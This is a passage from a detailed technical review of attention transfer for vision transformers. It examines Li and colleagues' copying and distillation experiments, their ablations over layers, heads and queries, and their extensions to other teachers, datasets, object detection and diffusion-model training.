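Attention transfer takes about a third longer per epoch than fine-tuning. This is expected, because computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as processing the image, and the frozen teacher only processes the image. At these speeds, 100 epochs take about 2,070 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 2,735 for attention transfer. A full distillation run of 200 epochs would take about 5,470 GPU-hours, against roughly 1,035 for 50 epochs of fine-tuning, so matching fine-tuning would take about five times as much computation. Both figures leave out pretraining,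 which either method requires. Li and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take 150,000 GPU-hours, which explains why they ran each one only once.

"On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers" suggests using distillation where sharing a model's weights would be a security risk, because the owner could send out attention maps instead. But the maps of 18 layers contain about 11 million numbers per image, so at two bytes each, one pass through ImageNet would produce nearly 30 terabytes. Random crops and blends also change the images in every epoch, so the owner would have to compute new maps each time or give up that variety.

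### Why distillation did better than copying

Li and colleagues attribute the 0.6-point difference to flexibility. A copied map stays fixed even where it suits the task badly, whereas under distillation the student can depart from the teacher's map if this lowers the classification error enough. As support, they cite the 85.6% from copying the fine-tuned model's maps. Those maps are also fixed, but because they already suit the task, copying them removes most of the difference.

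Accuracy fell steadily from 85.7% to 84.7% as λ decreased from 3 to 0.3. This complicates the explanation, because a lower λ gives the student more freedom to depart from the teacher. Freedom in the last layers seems a better explanation. With 18 layers distilled, the student can form its own maps in the top six, where MAE's are most likely to be specialized for reconstruction. Distilling all 24 layers at λ = 1 gave 85.1%, the same accuracy as copying all 24. These differences are small enough to need repeated runs, but they suggest that the student benefits from following the teacher closely in most layers and not at all in the last few.

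Differences between the training recipes may also contribute. Distillation trained for twice as long as copying and with stronger regularization. The copying recipe shares most of its settings with the default for fine-tuning, including layerwise learning rate decay. This multiplies the learning rate by 0.75 for each step down the network, so the bottom layer of a ViT-L learns at about 1/750 of the rate of the top layer. This suits a pretrained network, whose early layers should need little change, but a copying student's early layers start out random. Li and colleagues list freedom from this setting among the advantages of attention transfer, but their copying recipe keeps it, and they don't report a run without it. Copying might well have closed more than 77.8% of the gap under a recipe designed for random weights.

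### The link to theories of training dynamics

A student can build good features once it has good attention maps, but those maps are hard to learn from labels alone. To explain why, Li and colleagues draw on theoretical work on how transformers learn. Two of them, Yuandong Tian and Beidi Chen, had co-written *Scan and Snap* (2023), which analyzes a one-layer transformer, and *JoMA* (2024), which covers several layers and how attention interacts with MLPs.

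Li and colleagues argue that attention quickly learns which tokens often appear together. Rarer combinations are harder to learn because a large network can find many pairings that fit the training data by accident. The researchers therefore hold that a higher level of structure should explain these rare combinations, and that the lower layers should not learn them directly as pairs.

Suppose a patch of a dog's ear often occurs with patches of fur and patches of lawn. The ear and fur belong to the same object, while the lawn is there because people photograph dogs outdoors. Both pairings help a network predict the label "dog", and if it learns only from that label, little in the training images distinguishes them. A network that has grouped the patches into objects can treat the lawn as background.

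On this account, the pretrained maps record a hierarchy of parts and wholes that the teacher learned from the images, so a student that receives them avoids many accidental pairings and more of its training can go toward computing good features for each token. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a few example images. In one, the pretrained teacher's attention separates the object from a branch and the background, while a network trained from scratch attends to more of the irrelevant patches.

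Li and colleagues add a related argument from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks that happen to have favourable initial weights, and these can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Larger networks contain more subnetworks, so they are more likely to include a good one. Li and colleagues argue that good attention maps are unlikely to arise by luck and have to be learned in pretraining, because a layer has thousands of neurons but only a handful of maps (16 in a ViT-L). They suggest that an architecture with many more maps per layer might learn better from scratch.

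Both arguments fit the results, but the paper doesn't derive either mathematically or measure how many accidental pairings a student avoids. The random-teacher result shows only that untrained maps are poor, not why training from scratch fails to improve them enough. The hierarchy argument does lead to a testable prediction. If the higher levels of structure are the hard part to discover, copying maps from a teacher's later layers should help a student more than copying those from its early layers.

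## The 2024 controls: what in the attention matters, and whether the student copies the teacher

Li and colleagues tested whether a teacher's later attention maps help a student more than its early ones. They copied maps from only some of the 24 layers, starting from either the first layer or the last, and the student computed its own maps in the other layers.

| Layers copied | From the bottom | From the top |
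|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| 9 | 82.1% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 15 | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| 18 | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| 21 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 24 | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Transferring the later maps gives higher accuracy than transferring the earlier ones at every step, by up to 2.4 points, and transferring only the last 15 layers comes within 0.2 points of transferring all 24. Li and colleagues conclude that a vision transformer can learn good low-level features by itself if it is given a way to combine them into higher-level ones, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

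The training recipe makes this result more convincing. Its low learning rate in the early layers should have handicapped the students that had to learn their early maps themselves, yet these students did better. But another possible explanation is that the late maps carry more of the information the teacher has extracted from the image, since the teacher computes them from features that have already passed through most of the network. That information may help a student whether or not it concerns a hierarchy of parts and wholes.

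The student in the first row of the table copies no layers, so it is an ordinary ViT-L trained from scratch. It reaches only 76.1%, well below the 83.0% in the main results, probably because the copying recipe uses short training and weak regularization. Li and colleagues mention only one small change to that recipe for these runs. Copying all the maps adds 9.0 points under the same recipe, but only 2.1 points over a network trained from scratch with a suitable one. The 76.1% baseline is better for measuring how much a given set of maps contributes, and the 83.0% baseline is better for judging whether copying them is worthwhile at all.

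Copying only the first 18 layers gave 84.9%, slightly less than copying all 24. This suggests that distillation's advantage over copying didn't come from leaving the student free in the last six layers. However, the copying recipe seems to train free layers badly, so the same freedom could still be useful under the distillation recipe.

### Heads

Li and colleagues also copied only some of the 16 heads in each layer. Accuracy was 77.2% with 4 heads, 81.2% with 8 and 84.8% with 12, close to the 85.1% reached with all 16. They took the first heads in each layer, which is an arbitrary choice because the order of heads has no meaning. They suggest that picking heads by their diversity or the size of their activations might work better.

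Four heads in each of 24 layers make 96 maps, and so do all 16 heads in six layers. The two experiments can therefore be compared at equal numbers of maps:

| Maps copied per image | Some heads in every layer | All heads in the first layers | All heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 77.2% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| 192 | 81.2% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 288 | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.1% |

Copying complete layers helps much more than copying the same number of maps spread over the whole network. Copying the top six layers brings most of the benefit, while copying four heads in every layer brings little. Li and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, but one possible reason is that, in all 24 partly copied layers, the uncopied heads keep adding poorly routed information to the same token vectors as the copied heads.

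### Averaged maps

Another set of runs kept all the layers and heads but removed detail from the maps. Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's maps in four ways before the student copied them:

- Over images: each head has one fixed map, which it uses for every image.
- Over query tokens (the tokens that do the reading): within a head, all tokens read from the image in the same proportions.
- Over heads: each layer has a single map.
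- Over layers: the student uses the same 16 maps in every layer.

| Maps the student copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maps of an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Averaged over images | 79.7% |
| Averaged over query tokens | 79.9% |
| Averaged over heads | 82.2% |
| Averaged over layers | 82.7% |
| Unaltered | 85.1% |

All four averages score below the 83.0% of training from scratch. The run that averages over images is the most informative because it gives every image the same map. A fixed map can make a patch attend to its neighbours, but it can't make a patch on a dog attend to the rest of the dog, because the dog's position varies between photographs. The advantage of copying over training from scratch must therefore come from maps that are specific to each image. The averages over heads and layers are still specific to each image, but they fall short too, so the student also needs different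 maps in different heads and layers. Li and colleagues add that studies of average attention patterns, such as that of Walmer and colleagues, miss the property responsible for the benefit.

A student given fixed maps still scores 3.6 points more than one that learns its own attention (76.1%), apparently under the same recipe. This gain is 40% of the 9.0 points that the unaltered maps add. A general preference for certain positions thus seems to help when the training recipe is weak, though a network with a better recipe does well without it. The advantage of Trockman and Kolter's initialization likewise shrank under a stronger recipe.

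Li and colleagues think a search for better recipes could improve the averaged results, so the exact gaps between those results and 83.0% are tentative.

### Queries, keys and values

A student can copy one of the vectors that go into the attention block instead of the finished map. For example, if it copies the teacher's queries, it computes its own keys and values as usual.

| What the student copies | Each head computes | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
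|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | softmax(Q_t K_s^T)V_s | 85.6% | 96% |
| Keys | softmax(Q_s K_t^T)V_s | 84.4% | 52% |
| Values | softmax(Q_s K_s^T)V_t | 84.4% | 52% |
| Queries and keys (the map) | softmax(Q_t K_t^T)V_s | 85.1% | 78% |

Copying the queries alone works better than copying the whole map. Li and colleagues suggest that this lets the student form maps that suit classification better than the teacher's. As evidence, they note that copying the fine-tuned model's maps also gave 85.6%. They infer that queries matter more than keys, and compare this with language models, which still work well when each layer has far fewer keys and values.

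The sizes of these vectors suggest how that flexibility might work. Each of a ViT-L's 16 heads has a 64-entry query for every token, so each token has 1,024 query entries, as many as the token vector itself. A token's queries can therefore hold nearly everything in its features. The student can't access the queries directly, because it uses them only in dot products with its own keys. But it can learn keys that make its routing depend on whatever in the teacher's features helps with classification. Copying queries thus gives the student access to more of the teacher than copying maps does, so the 85.6% from copied queries is weaker evidence about pretrained routing.

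The result for values deserves more discussion than the paper gives it. This student receives a form of the teacher's features in every layer, but has to learn for itself which tokens should attend to which. Because tokens exchange only the teacher's values, whatever the student's MLPs compute for one token can affect others only by changing the attention weights. Despite this restriction, the student closes half the gap and scores only 0.7 points less than one with copied maps.

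This doesn't show that features are nearly as valuable as routing. The teacher's values in layer 12 contain information that its attention maps gathered from other tokens in the eleven layers below, so they include the results of its routing. The maps also depend on the features, so the results in the table are compatible with both having considerable value.

Because copied queries did so well, Li and colleagues also tried distilling them, training the student to reproduce the teacher's queries. Accuracy fell to 81.3%, below training from scratch and 4.4 points below distilling the maps. Their explanation is that useful keys may be hard to learn while the student's queries are still changing, and that Attention Distillation already lets the student adjust its maps, so distilling queries adds no flexibility.

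A third reason may be that matching the queries demands much more than matching the map. If R is any rotation, then

(QR)(KR)^T = QRR^TK^T = QK^T,

so a student could rotate its queries and keys together and still have exactly the teacher's map. Distilling the queries rules out all these equivalent solutions except one. The student also has to produce 1,024 particular numbers per token by a linear projection of its own features, which comes close to having to reproduce the teacher's features. In fact, distilling MAE's features directly gave the same accuracy, 81.3%, though the exact match may be a coincidence.

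If this is right, distilling queries should work when the teacher's features already suit the task. Qin and colleagues later tested this with a DeiT-S teacher, which had learned to classify ImageNet from labels. After 20 epochs, distilling the queries gave 77.0%, distilling the maps gave 75.6%, and training without transfer gave 63.1%. So distilling queries can work, and the 2024 failure may have come from the mismatch between reconstruction and classification.

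### Comparing the maps themselves

To find out why copied queries work so well, Li and colleagues compared the maps of several trained networks with those of the teacher and of the fine-tuned model. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is zero for identical rows and at most log 2, about 0.69. For the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the average m is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the divergence is about 0.25.

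Deciding which heads to compare is difficult because a layer's output doesn't depend on the order of its heads, so head 3 in one network may do the same job as head 7 in another. The researchers tried four methods: comparing heads with the same number, using the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total divergence, comparing each head with its closest counterpart even if several share one, and averaging all heads in a layer before comparing.

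Most results were as expected under all four. The distilled student's maps stay close to the teacher's up to layer 18, the last layer with a matching loss. The fine-tuned model's maps drift from the teacher's mainly in the later layers. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) found a similar contrast in a ViT-S, where the average KL divergence from the teacher was 0.017 for distilled students and 1.65 for fine-tuned models.

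The student with copied queries didn't fit the explanation. Its maps were only somewhat similar to the teacher's, and less similar than those of the student with copied keys, which was 1.2 points less accurate. The copied-query student's maps weren't close to the fine-tuned model's either, so the two models' shared accuracy of 85.6% is poor evidence that the student's flexibility let it learn the maps that fine-tuning produces. Li and colleagues describe the student's maps as similar to the teacher's in the main text but as consistently dissimilar in an appendix caption. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why copying the queries works so well.

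They also show that their divergence measure can be large even when two layers compute the same output. Suppose a layer with two heads has to average the values over the whole image. One network could use a head for the top half and a head for the bottom half, each contributing half of the result, while another could divide the image into left and right. The outputs are identical, but the divergence between any head of one and any head of the other is about 0.35, so no pairing of heads can reduce it. Averaging each layer's heads before comparing them gives zero here, but this method fails when a head's values are all zero, because its map still enters the average even though the head has no effect on the output. A high divergence is therefore hard to interpret, though a low one is good evidence that two networks route information alike.

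Pictures of the class token's attention agree with the measurements for distillation. In the examples Li and colleagues show, the student's maps in a distilled middle layer generally match the teacher's, with small differences. At the top of the network, where the student was not trained to match the teacher, its map looks like that of a network trained from scratch.

### Whether the student relearns the teacher's features

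A student that matches the teacher's maps so closely might also end up with its features. The maps certainly contain enough numbers for this to be a concern. A ViT-L computes 24 × 16 × 197 × 197 attention weights per image, or about 15 million. Li and colleagues also give a lower count, because the queries and keys determine the maps and have fewer entries:

24 layers × 16 heads × 197 tokens × 64 entries × 2 ≈ 9.7 million.

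The image has only about 150,000 numbers, so the student gets roughly 64 times as many from the teacher's attention maps as from the image. Many of the numbers in the maps are surely redundant. But if a student could reconstruct the teacher's features from them, attention transfer would just be an indirect way of passing on features, and we would learn little about routing from its success.

The researchers first compared features with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take n inputs and let X hold one network's vectors for them, one per row, after subtracting the average row. Let Y hold another network's vectors for the same inputs. The table XX^T then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs according to the first network, and YY^T does the same for the second. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables:

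CKA = ⟨XX^T, YY^T⟩ / (‖XX^T‖ ‖YY^T‖)

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. CKA is 1 if the two networks' similarity tables are the same up to an overall scale, and 0 if the tables are uncorrelated. It compares pairs of inputs because entry 5 of a vector means different things in different networks. Rotating all of a network's vectors by R doesn't change its table, since (XR)(XR)^T = XX^T.

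Li and colleagues compared each layer of a student with the corresponding layer of the fine-tuned MAE model. Both copying and distillation produced students quite dissimilar to that model, about as dissimilar as a network trained from scratch. The pretrained MAE model was very similar to the fine-tuned one in the early layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes, so the measure does detect shared features where they should exist.

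The researchers chose the fine-tuned model for the comparison because fine-tuning changes the later features considerably to suit classification. The comparison therefore covers the pretrained teacher's features only in the early layers, where the two models' features are nearly the same. In the later layers, a student could resemble the pretrained teacher without resembling the fine-tuned model. That seems unlikely for a network learning to classify, but the comparison doesn't rule it out.

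CKA can also miss shared information. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't capture the similarity between features that differ by an invertible nonlinear transformation, even though each set could be computed from the other. And because the dot products sum over all the entries of a vector, a few directions with large variation can dominate the result. This matters most for distillation, where the student must be able to compute the teacher's maps from its own features. Either quite different features can produce the same maps, or the part that produces them is too small to noticeably affect CKA.

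### Ensembles

In the second test, Li and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of two networks and measured the accuracy of the resulting predictions. Averaging can improve accuracy when the networks make different mistakes, but not when they are identical.

| Networks combined | Accuracy of each | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned MAE and from scratch | 85.7%, 83.0% | 85.7% |
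| Fine-tuned MAE and Attention Copy | 85.7%, 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuned MAE and Attention Distillation | 85.7%, 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Two fine-tuned MAE models | 85.8%, 86.0% | 86.2% |

The 86.3% is hard to interpret without the last row, because ensembling separately trained networks usually improves accuracy. The version Li and colleagues posted in November 2024 lacked this comparison, which they added for the conference proceedings. By then they had accidentally deleted the original MAE checkpoint, so they pretrained a new MAE and fine-tuned it twice.

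The 2024 paper takes the higher accuracy of the mixed ensemble as a sign that attention transfer gives less correlated predictions. The difference of 0.1 points is too small to show that, since a single run has a standard deviation of up to 0.2. The gains from ensembling are better evidence. Combining the distilled student with the fine-tuned model adds 0.6 points to the accuracy of each, while combining the two fine-tuned models adds 0.3 points to their average, even though they are individually stronger. The student's mistakes therefore seem to overlap less with the fine-tuned model's than a second fine-tuned model's would.

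That is a fairly weak test, since the two fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained weights. A better comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would use two models fine-tuned from separately pretrained MAEs. If they also gained 0.6 points, the distilled student would be no more different from the fine-tuned model than a model fine-tuned from another MAE is.

Ensemble accuracy also depends on how accurate the individual networks are. The network trained from scratch never used the teacher, but adding it to the fine-tuned model doesn't improve accuracy, because it is 2.7 points less accurate. Two networks can also make different mistakes with the same features, because their classifiers can weigh those features differently. Together with the CKA results, the ensembles make it unlikely that the student is a close copy of the fine-tuned model, but they can't show how much of the teacher's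 knowledge the student has acquired in another form.

### Mixing one network's maps with another's features

Attention transfer can also test pretrained features more directly, by giving the maps to a student that already has some. Li and colleagues initialized students with pretrained weights and gave them maps from the same or a different pretrained network. The last two columns of this table show what randomly initialized students reached with the same maps:

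| Maps from | Student initialized from | Accuracy | Random student, copying | Random student, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | MAE | 85.4% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| MoCo-v3 | MAE | 82.9% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| FLIP | MAE | 84.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| MAE | FLIP | 83.2% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

A student that started with MAE's features and copied FLIP's maps did 2.4 points worse than one that started from random weights and copied the same maps. A student with FLIP's features and MAE's maps reached 83.2%, hardly more than a network trained from scratch, while an ordinary fine-tuned FLIP model reaches 87.4%. Pretrained features seem to depend on the maps they developed with, while random weights can adapt to any of them.

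It isn't clear which method produced these results. Li and colleagues describe them as Attention Distillation, but their table includes four randomly initialized students whose accuracies (72.7% with an untrained teacher, 85.1% with MAE, 82.5% with MoCo-v3 and 86.6% with FLIP) exactly match those they report elsewhere for Attention Copy. For distillation, they report 76.3%, 85.7%, 83.3% and 86.1%. Most likely all the runs used copying and the description is wrong, though the researchers may have reused the copying results only for the random students.

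The meaning of the first two rows depends on whether the runs used copying or distillation. If they used copying, MAE's features raised accuracy by 0.3 points with MAE's maps and 0.4 points with MoCo-v3's; if they used distillation, the features lowered it by the same amounts. The researchers' summary, that the pretrained students did worse than randomly initialized ones, holds for all four rows only under distillation. They also write that these students beat training from scratch, which isn't true of the 82.9% result. Either way, a student with the teacher's maps gained or lost very little by also starting with the teacher's features, and differences this small could be chance.

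This is some of the paper's most direct evidence that pretrained features add little once a network has the pretrained attention maps, at least on ImageNet. But Li and colleagues call the results preliminary, because a pretrained student may need a different training recipe from a randomly initialized one, and they expect that further tuning could improve the results significantly.

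## Other teachers, datasets, model sizes and tasks, 2024 to 2025

Nearly all the experiments so far used an MAE teacher, a ViT-L and ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues also varied the teacher's pretraining method, the model size, the dataset and the task. They write that attention transfer works for all the pretraining methods they tried. The share of the gap closed is a good way to check this, because some methods improve on training from scratch by more than four points and others by less than one.

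The 2024 distillation results in the tables below all use a distillation weight of λ = 1, so the figure for the MAE teacher and ViT-L is 85.3%, not the 85.7% of the main result.

### Teachers with other kinds of pretraining

The DINO teacher and its student are ViT-Bs, and the rest are ViT-Ls. The percentages in brackets are shares of the gap closed.

| Teacher | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
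|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 83.0% | 87.4% | 86.6% (82%) | 86.1% (70%) |
| MAE | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.1% (78%) | 85.3% (85%) |
| MoCo-v3 | 83.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% (−50%) | 83.3% (30%) |
| DINO | 82.5% | 83.2% | 82.3% (−29%) | 82.8% (43%) |

A student that copies FLIP's attention maps and learns all its own features from ImageNet scores 0.9 points higher than a network fine-tuned from all of MAE's weights. Copying requires running FLIP on every test image, but the distilled student runs alone and still reaches 86.1%.

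FLIP is also the only teacher in the table for which copying beat distillation. This may be because distillation covers only the first 18 layers by default. MAE's last maps probably suit reconstruction, so a student loses little without them, but FLIP's last layers produce a vector that matches a caption, which is much closer to naming the object in the picture. A larger λ might also have narrowed the difference, since raising λ added 0.4 points with MAE.

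With MoCo-v3 and DINO, copying gave lower accuracy than training from scratch. Copying achieved most of the benefit of pretraining only with FLIP and MAE, although Li and colleagues write that it did so for each pretraining method. Distillation beat training from scratch by 0.3 points with both MoCo-v3 and DINO, but two single runs could easily differ that much by chance. This variation also makes the shares of the pretraining benefit imprecise for these two teachers. An error of 0.3 points changes the share by 30 percentage points for MoCo-v3, where pretraining adds 1.0 point, but by only 7 for FLIP, where it adds 4.4.

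The claim that the method works for every teacher is easier to defend when the baseline is weaker. A ViT-L trained with almost the same recipe as copying, but without transferred maps, reached only 76.1%. MoCo-v3's maps add 6.4 points to that, MAE's 9.0 and FLIP's 10.5, so all three sets of maps contain useful routing. But anyone who already had a good recipe for training from scratch would gain nothing by copying MoCo-v3's maps. Qin and colleagues later found four families of teachers that do worse than no transfer even under the same recipe. They count all the 2024 teachers as successful, although their benchmark doesn't include FLIP.

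### Model size

Li and colleagues repeated the MAE experiment with a smaller and a larger network:

| Model | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.5% | 83.6% | 82.0% (−45%) | 83.4% (82%) |
| ViT-L | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.1% (78%) | 85.3% (85%) |
| ViT-H | 83.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% (79%) | 86.3% (85%) |

At λ = 1, distillation closes almost the same share of the gap at all three sizes. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the main result is not peculiar to ViT-L. (A ViT-B has only 12 layers, so the default of 18 can't apply to it, and the researchers don't say how many they distilled.)

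Copying looks much less consistent, with a share of −45% for ViT-B and 79% for ViT-H. The results are more alike in accuracy, where copying scores 0.6 to 1.6 points below fine-tuning across both tables. This loss is small where pretraining adds three or four points, but it cancels the whole gain where pretraining adds about one point, as with ViT-B, MoCo-v3 and DINO. The negative shares therefore don't necessarily mean that these teachers' maps are especially poor, since the copying recipe, with its short training and low learning rate in the early layers, could cause much of the loss for all of them.

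Going from ViT-B to ViT-H adds only 0.5 points with training from scratch, but 3.3 with fine-tuning and 4.1 with copying. Li and colleagues conclude that a network needs proper routing before it can use extra capacity. That is plausible, but the larger student in this experiment also had a larger teacher. A ViT-H supplies 512 maps per image and a ViT-B only 144, and the larger teacher's maps may also be better. Separating these effects would require giving students of different sizes maps from the same teacher. Li and colleagues suggest pretraining a small model and transferring its maps to a larger one, but leave this to future work.

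### Pretraining on different images

In the main experiment, the teacher learned from ImageNet-1K, the same photographs that the student later classified. Li and colleagues also pretrained MAE on two other datasets, ImageNet-22K and COCO, and kept ImageNet-1K for the student's task. ImageNet-22K is much larger than ImageNet-1K and includes its 1,000 classes. COCO has roughly a tenth as many photographs as ImageNet-1K and shows everyday scenes, usually with several objects in each.

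| MAE pretrained on | Fine-tuning | Attention Copy | Share of the gap closed by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 85.7% | 85.1% | 78% |
| ImageNet-22K | 85.5% | 84.4% | 56% |
| COCO | 85.2% | 83.1% | 5% |

Pretraining on COCO lowers fine-tuning accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.5 points, which is still 2.2 points above training from scratch. Copying the frozen COCO maps, however, loses nearly all its advantage over training from scratch, with only 0.1 points left. Fine-tuning's larger gain could come from the features. It could also come from the maps, if they only need some adjustment, since fine-tuning can adjust them and copying can't. Distillation results would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the paper doesn't report them for COCO.

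The opposite experiment used an MAE teacher pretrained on ImageNet and trained the student on iNaturalist, a series of datasets of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. Some species have many photographs and others very few.

| Dataset | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 75.9% | 69.1% (74%) | 69.3% (75%) |
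| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 79.9% | 71.8% (48%) | 74.1% (63%) |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 83.8% | 77.9% (66%) | 80.0% (78%) |

On iNaturalist, the attention maps still bring most of the benefit of pretraining. Distilled students score 9.8 to 19.6 points above students trained from scratch, closing 63% to 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, compared with 85% on ImageNet at the same λ. They score 3.8 to 6.6 points below fine-tuned models, a much larger shortfall than on ImageNet. Li and colleagues present these results as a limitation and conclude that attention transfer does not work well when the two datasets differ.

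Qin and colleagues found large gains on the same datasets with a ViT-S trained for only 20 epochs. Distilling DINO's attention maps scored 15.5 to 19.4 points higher than training from scratch on iNaturalist, and 12.0 points higher on ImageNet. They don't report fine-tuning results for comparison, and such a short schedule favours any method that gives the student a head start. Even so, the iNaturalist gains show that attention maps from a teacher trained on ImageNet can help a student tell species apart.

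### Why a change of dataset hurts

Li and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because the teacher's frozen maps are ill-suited to the new dataset. For example, a teacher pretrained on ImageNet may spread a token's attention over a whole bird, even when two similar species differ only in the colour of a wing bar. A student that copies the maps can't redirect the attention to the wing, so it can only learn the features that work best with attention spread over the whole bird.

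On iNaturalist, distillation improves on copying by 0.2, 2.3 and 2.1 points but remains well short of fine-tuning each time. Freezing the attention maps therefore probably isn't the whole problem, because a distilled student can depart from the teacher's maps. Another explanation is that the student lacks the pretrained features. On ImageNet it can learn its own from more than a thousand photographs per class, but for a rare species it may have only a handful. A fine-tuned model starts with features that already respond to textures and shapes, so it needs fewer examples.

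The researchers copied the maps of a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the paper doesn't include the same experiment on iNaturalist. If maps from a model fine-tuned on iNaturalist brought a new student close to fine-tuning, ill-suited maps would be the main cause of the loss. Otherwise, the missing features would be the more likely cause.

FLIP's result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. FLIP was pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, which differs from ImageNet at least as much as ImageNet-22K does. Yet copying FLIP's maps closes 82% of the gap, slightly more than copying those of the MAE teacher pretrained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues note that the change of dataset affects FLIP less, but don't explain why. Conversely, MoCo-v3 and DINO were both pretrained on ImageNet, but copying their maps gave worse results than training from scratch.

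Matching datasets are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good maps. FLIP's two billion pretraining images may include many that resemble ImageNet's, and captions usually name the objects in a picture, which brings its pretraining task closer to classification. COCO, by contrast, is small and its scenes are crowded. The breadth of the pretraining images and the pretraining task probably both matter, but the experiments change them together, so their effects can't be separated. Distillation also trails fine-tuning when test images differ from the training images.

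### Object detection

In classification, the student only has to name the main object. Li and colleagues also tried object detection on COCO, where a network has to find every object of certain kinds and draw a box around each one. The usual score, average precision (AP), is higher when the boxes are correctly labelled and fit the objects closely. A second version of AP uses exact outlines (masks) instead of boxes.

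The teacher was a ViT-B that the researchers pretrained with MAE on COCO so that the datasets would match. They simplified the standard detection setup by using smaller images (448 by 448 pixels), which allowed every token to attend to the whole image, and by removing an extra kind of position embedding.

| Score | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Attention Distillation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
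| Box AP | 39.1 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 63% |
| Mask AP | 34.6 | 40.6 | 38.7 | 68% |

Distillation raises box AP by 4.5 points, and fine-tuning raises it by 7.2. The maps again account for most of the gain, but the share is smaller than the 82% that the same size of network reached on ImageNet, and the change of dataset can't explain the difference this time. Pretrained features may be more useful for detection because it depends on the content of every patch token, not just on a summary of the image. COCO also has far fewer images than ImageNet from which a student could learn its own features.

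Li and colleagues expect the remaining gap to shrink with a ViT-L, based on their results for different model sizes, but those results give little support for this. Distillation matches fine-tuning for ViT-L only at λ = 3. At λ = 1 it trails fine-tuning, and the gap grows with model size, from 0.2 points for ViT-B to 0.4 for ViT-L and 0.6 for ViT-H.

### Image generation

A diffusion transformer contains the same attention blocks and MLPs as a vision transformer, but it produces images. In training, it receives an image with random noise added and learns to predict how to remove the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training is slow, and an earlier method, REPA (representation alignment), speeds it up by making the features in one of the network's middle layers more similar to those of a pretrained vision transformer.

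Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, extended REPA to attention maps, partly because of the 2024 results on classification. Their method is called HASTE. For the largest model, with 28 layers and 675 million parameters, it works like this:

1. The teacher, a ViT-B pretrained with DINOv2, processes the clean image and computes its features and maps.
2. The student, which starts from random weights, processes a compressed and noisy version of the same image.
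3. A small MLP projects the student's tokens from a middle layer into the teacher's feature space. The feature loss falls as the cosine similarity between the two rises.
4. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the maps of the teacher's last four layers and those of the student's layers 5 to 8.
5. Training minimizes the denoising loss plus 0.5 times each of these two losses.
6. After 250,000 steps, or about 50 epochs, the researchers drop both alignment losses and continue with the denoising loss alone.

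The teacher has 12 heads per layer and the student has 16, so four of the student's heads in each matched layer have no target. The researchers justify this by citing Li and colleagues, who found that copying 12 of 16 heads works nearly as well as copying all of them. They match only middle layers because the student's first layers have to handle noise that is absent from the teacher's inputs, and its last layers have to produce fine detail. In a somewhat smaller student, matching four layers gave better images than matching two or six.

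#### Attention maps alone

The researchers tested each loss separately on the largest model. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better.

| Alignment | FID after 40 epochs | FID after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features only | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Attention maps only | 13.6 | 8.5 |
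| Both | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Both, stopped after 50 epochs | not applicable | 5.3 |

The run with only attention maps applies Attention Distillation to a new task. It achieves almost 80% of the improvement from matching features after 40 epochs, and 86% after 100. The teacher was not trained to generate images. It belongs to the DINOv2 family, one of the four that Qin and colleagues found to fail as teachers for classification, so a teacher's failure on one task doesn't make its maps useless for another.

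Features did better than maps at both points, whereas in the 2024 classification experiments MAE's maps did much better than its features. Besides the task, the two comparisons differ in the teacher, since DINOv2's features separate classes well without further training and MAE's don't. HASTE also matches features in one layer through a learned projection, which leaves the student more freedom than reproducing them exactly. The researchers didn't start a diffusion transformer from the teacher's weights, so there is no upper reference like fine-tuning. Without one, the table shows that maps speed up training, but not what share of pretraining's benefit they transfer.

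In a smaller student, matching features also made the attention maps more like the teacher's, though slowly and incompletely. Matching only the maps increased the cosine similarity between the student's features and the teacher's. This would suggest that a distilled student partly relearns the teacher's features, which Li and colleagues found little sign of in classification. But the evidence is weak because the researchers compared the two networks' vectors entry by entry, and the same entry needn't represent the same thing in both networks.

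#### Why alignment stops early

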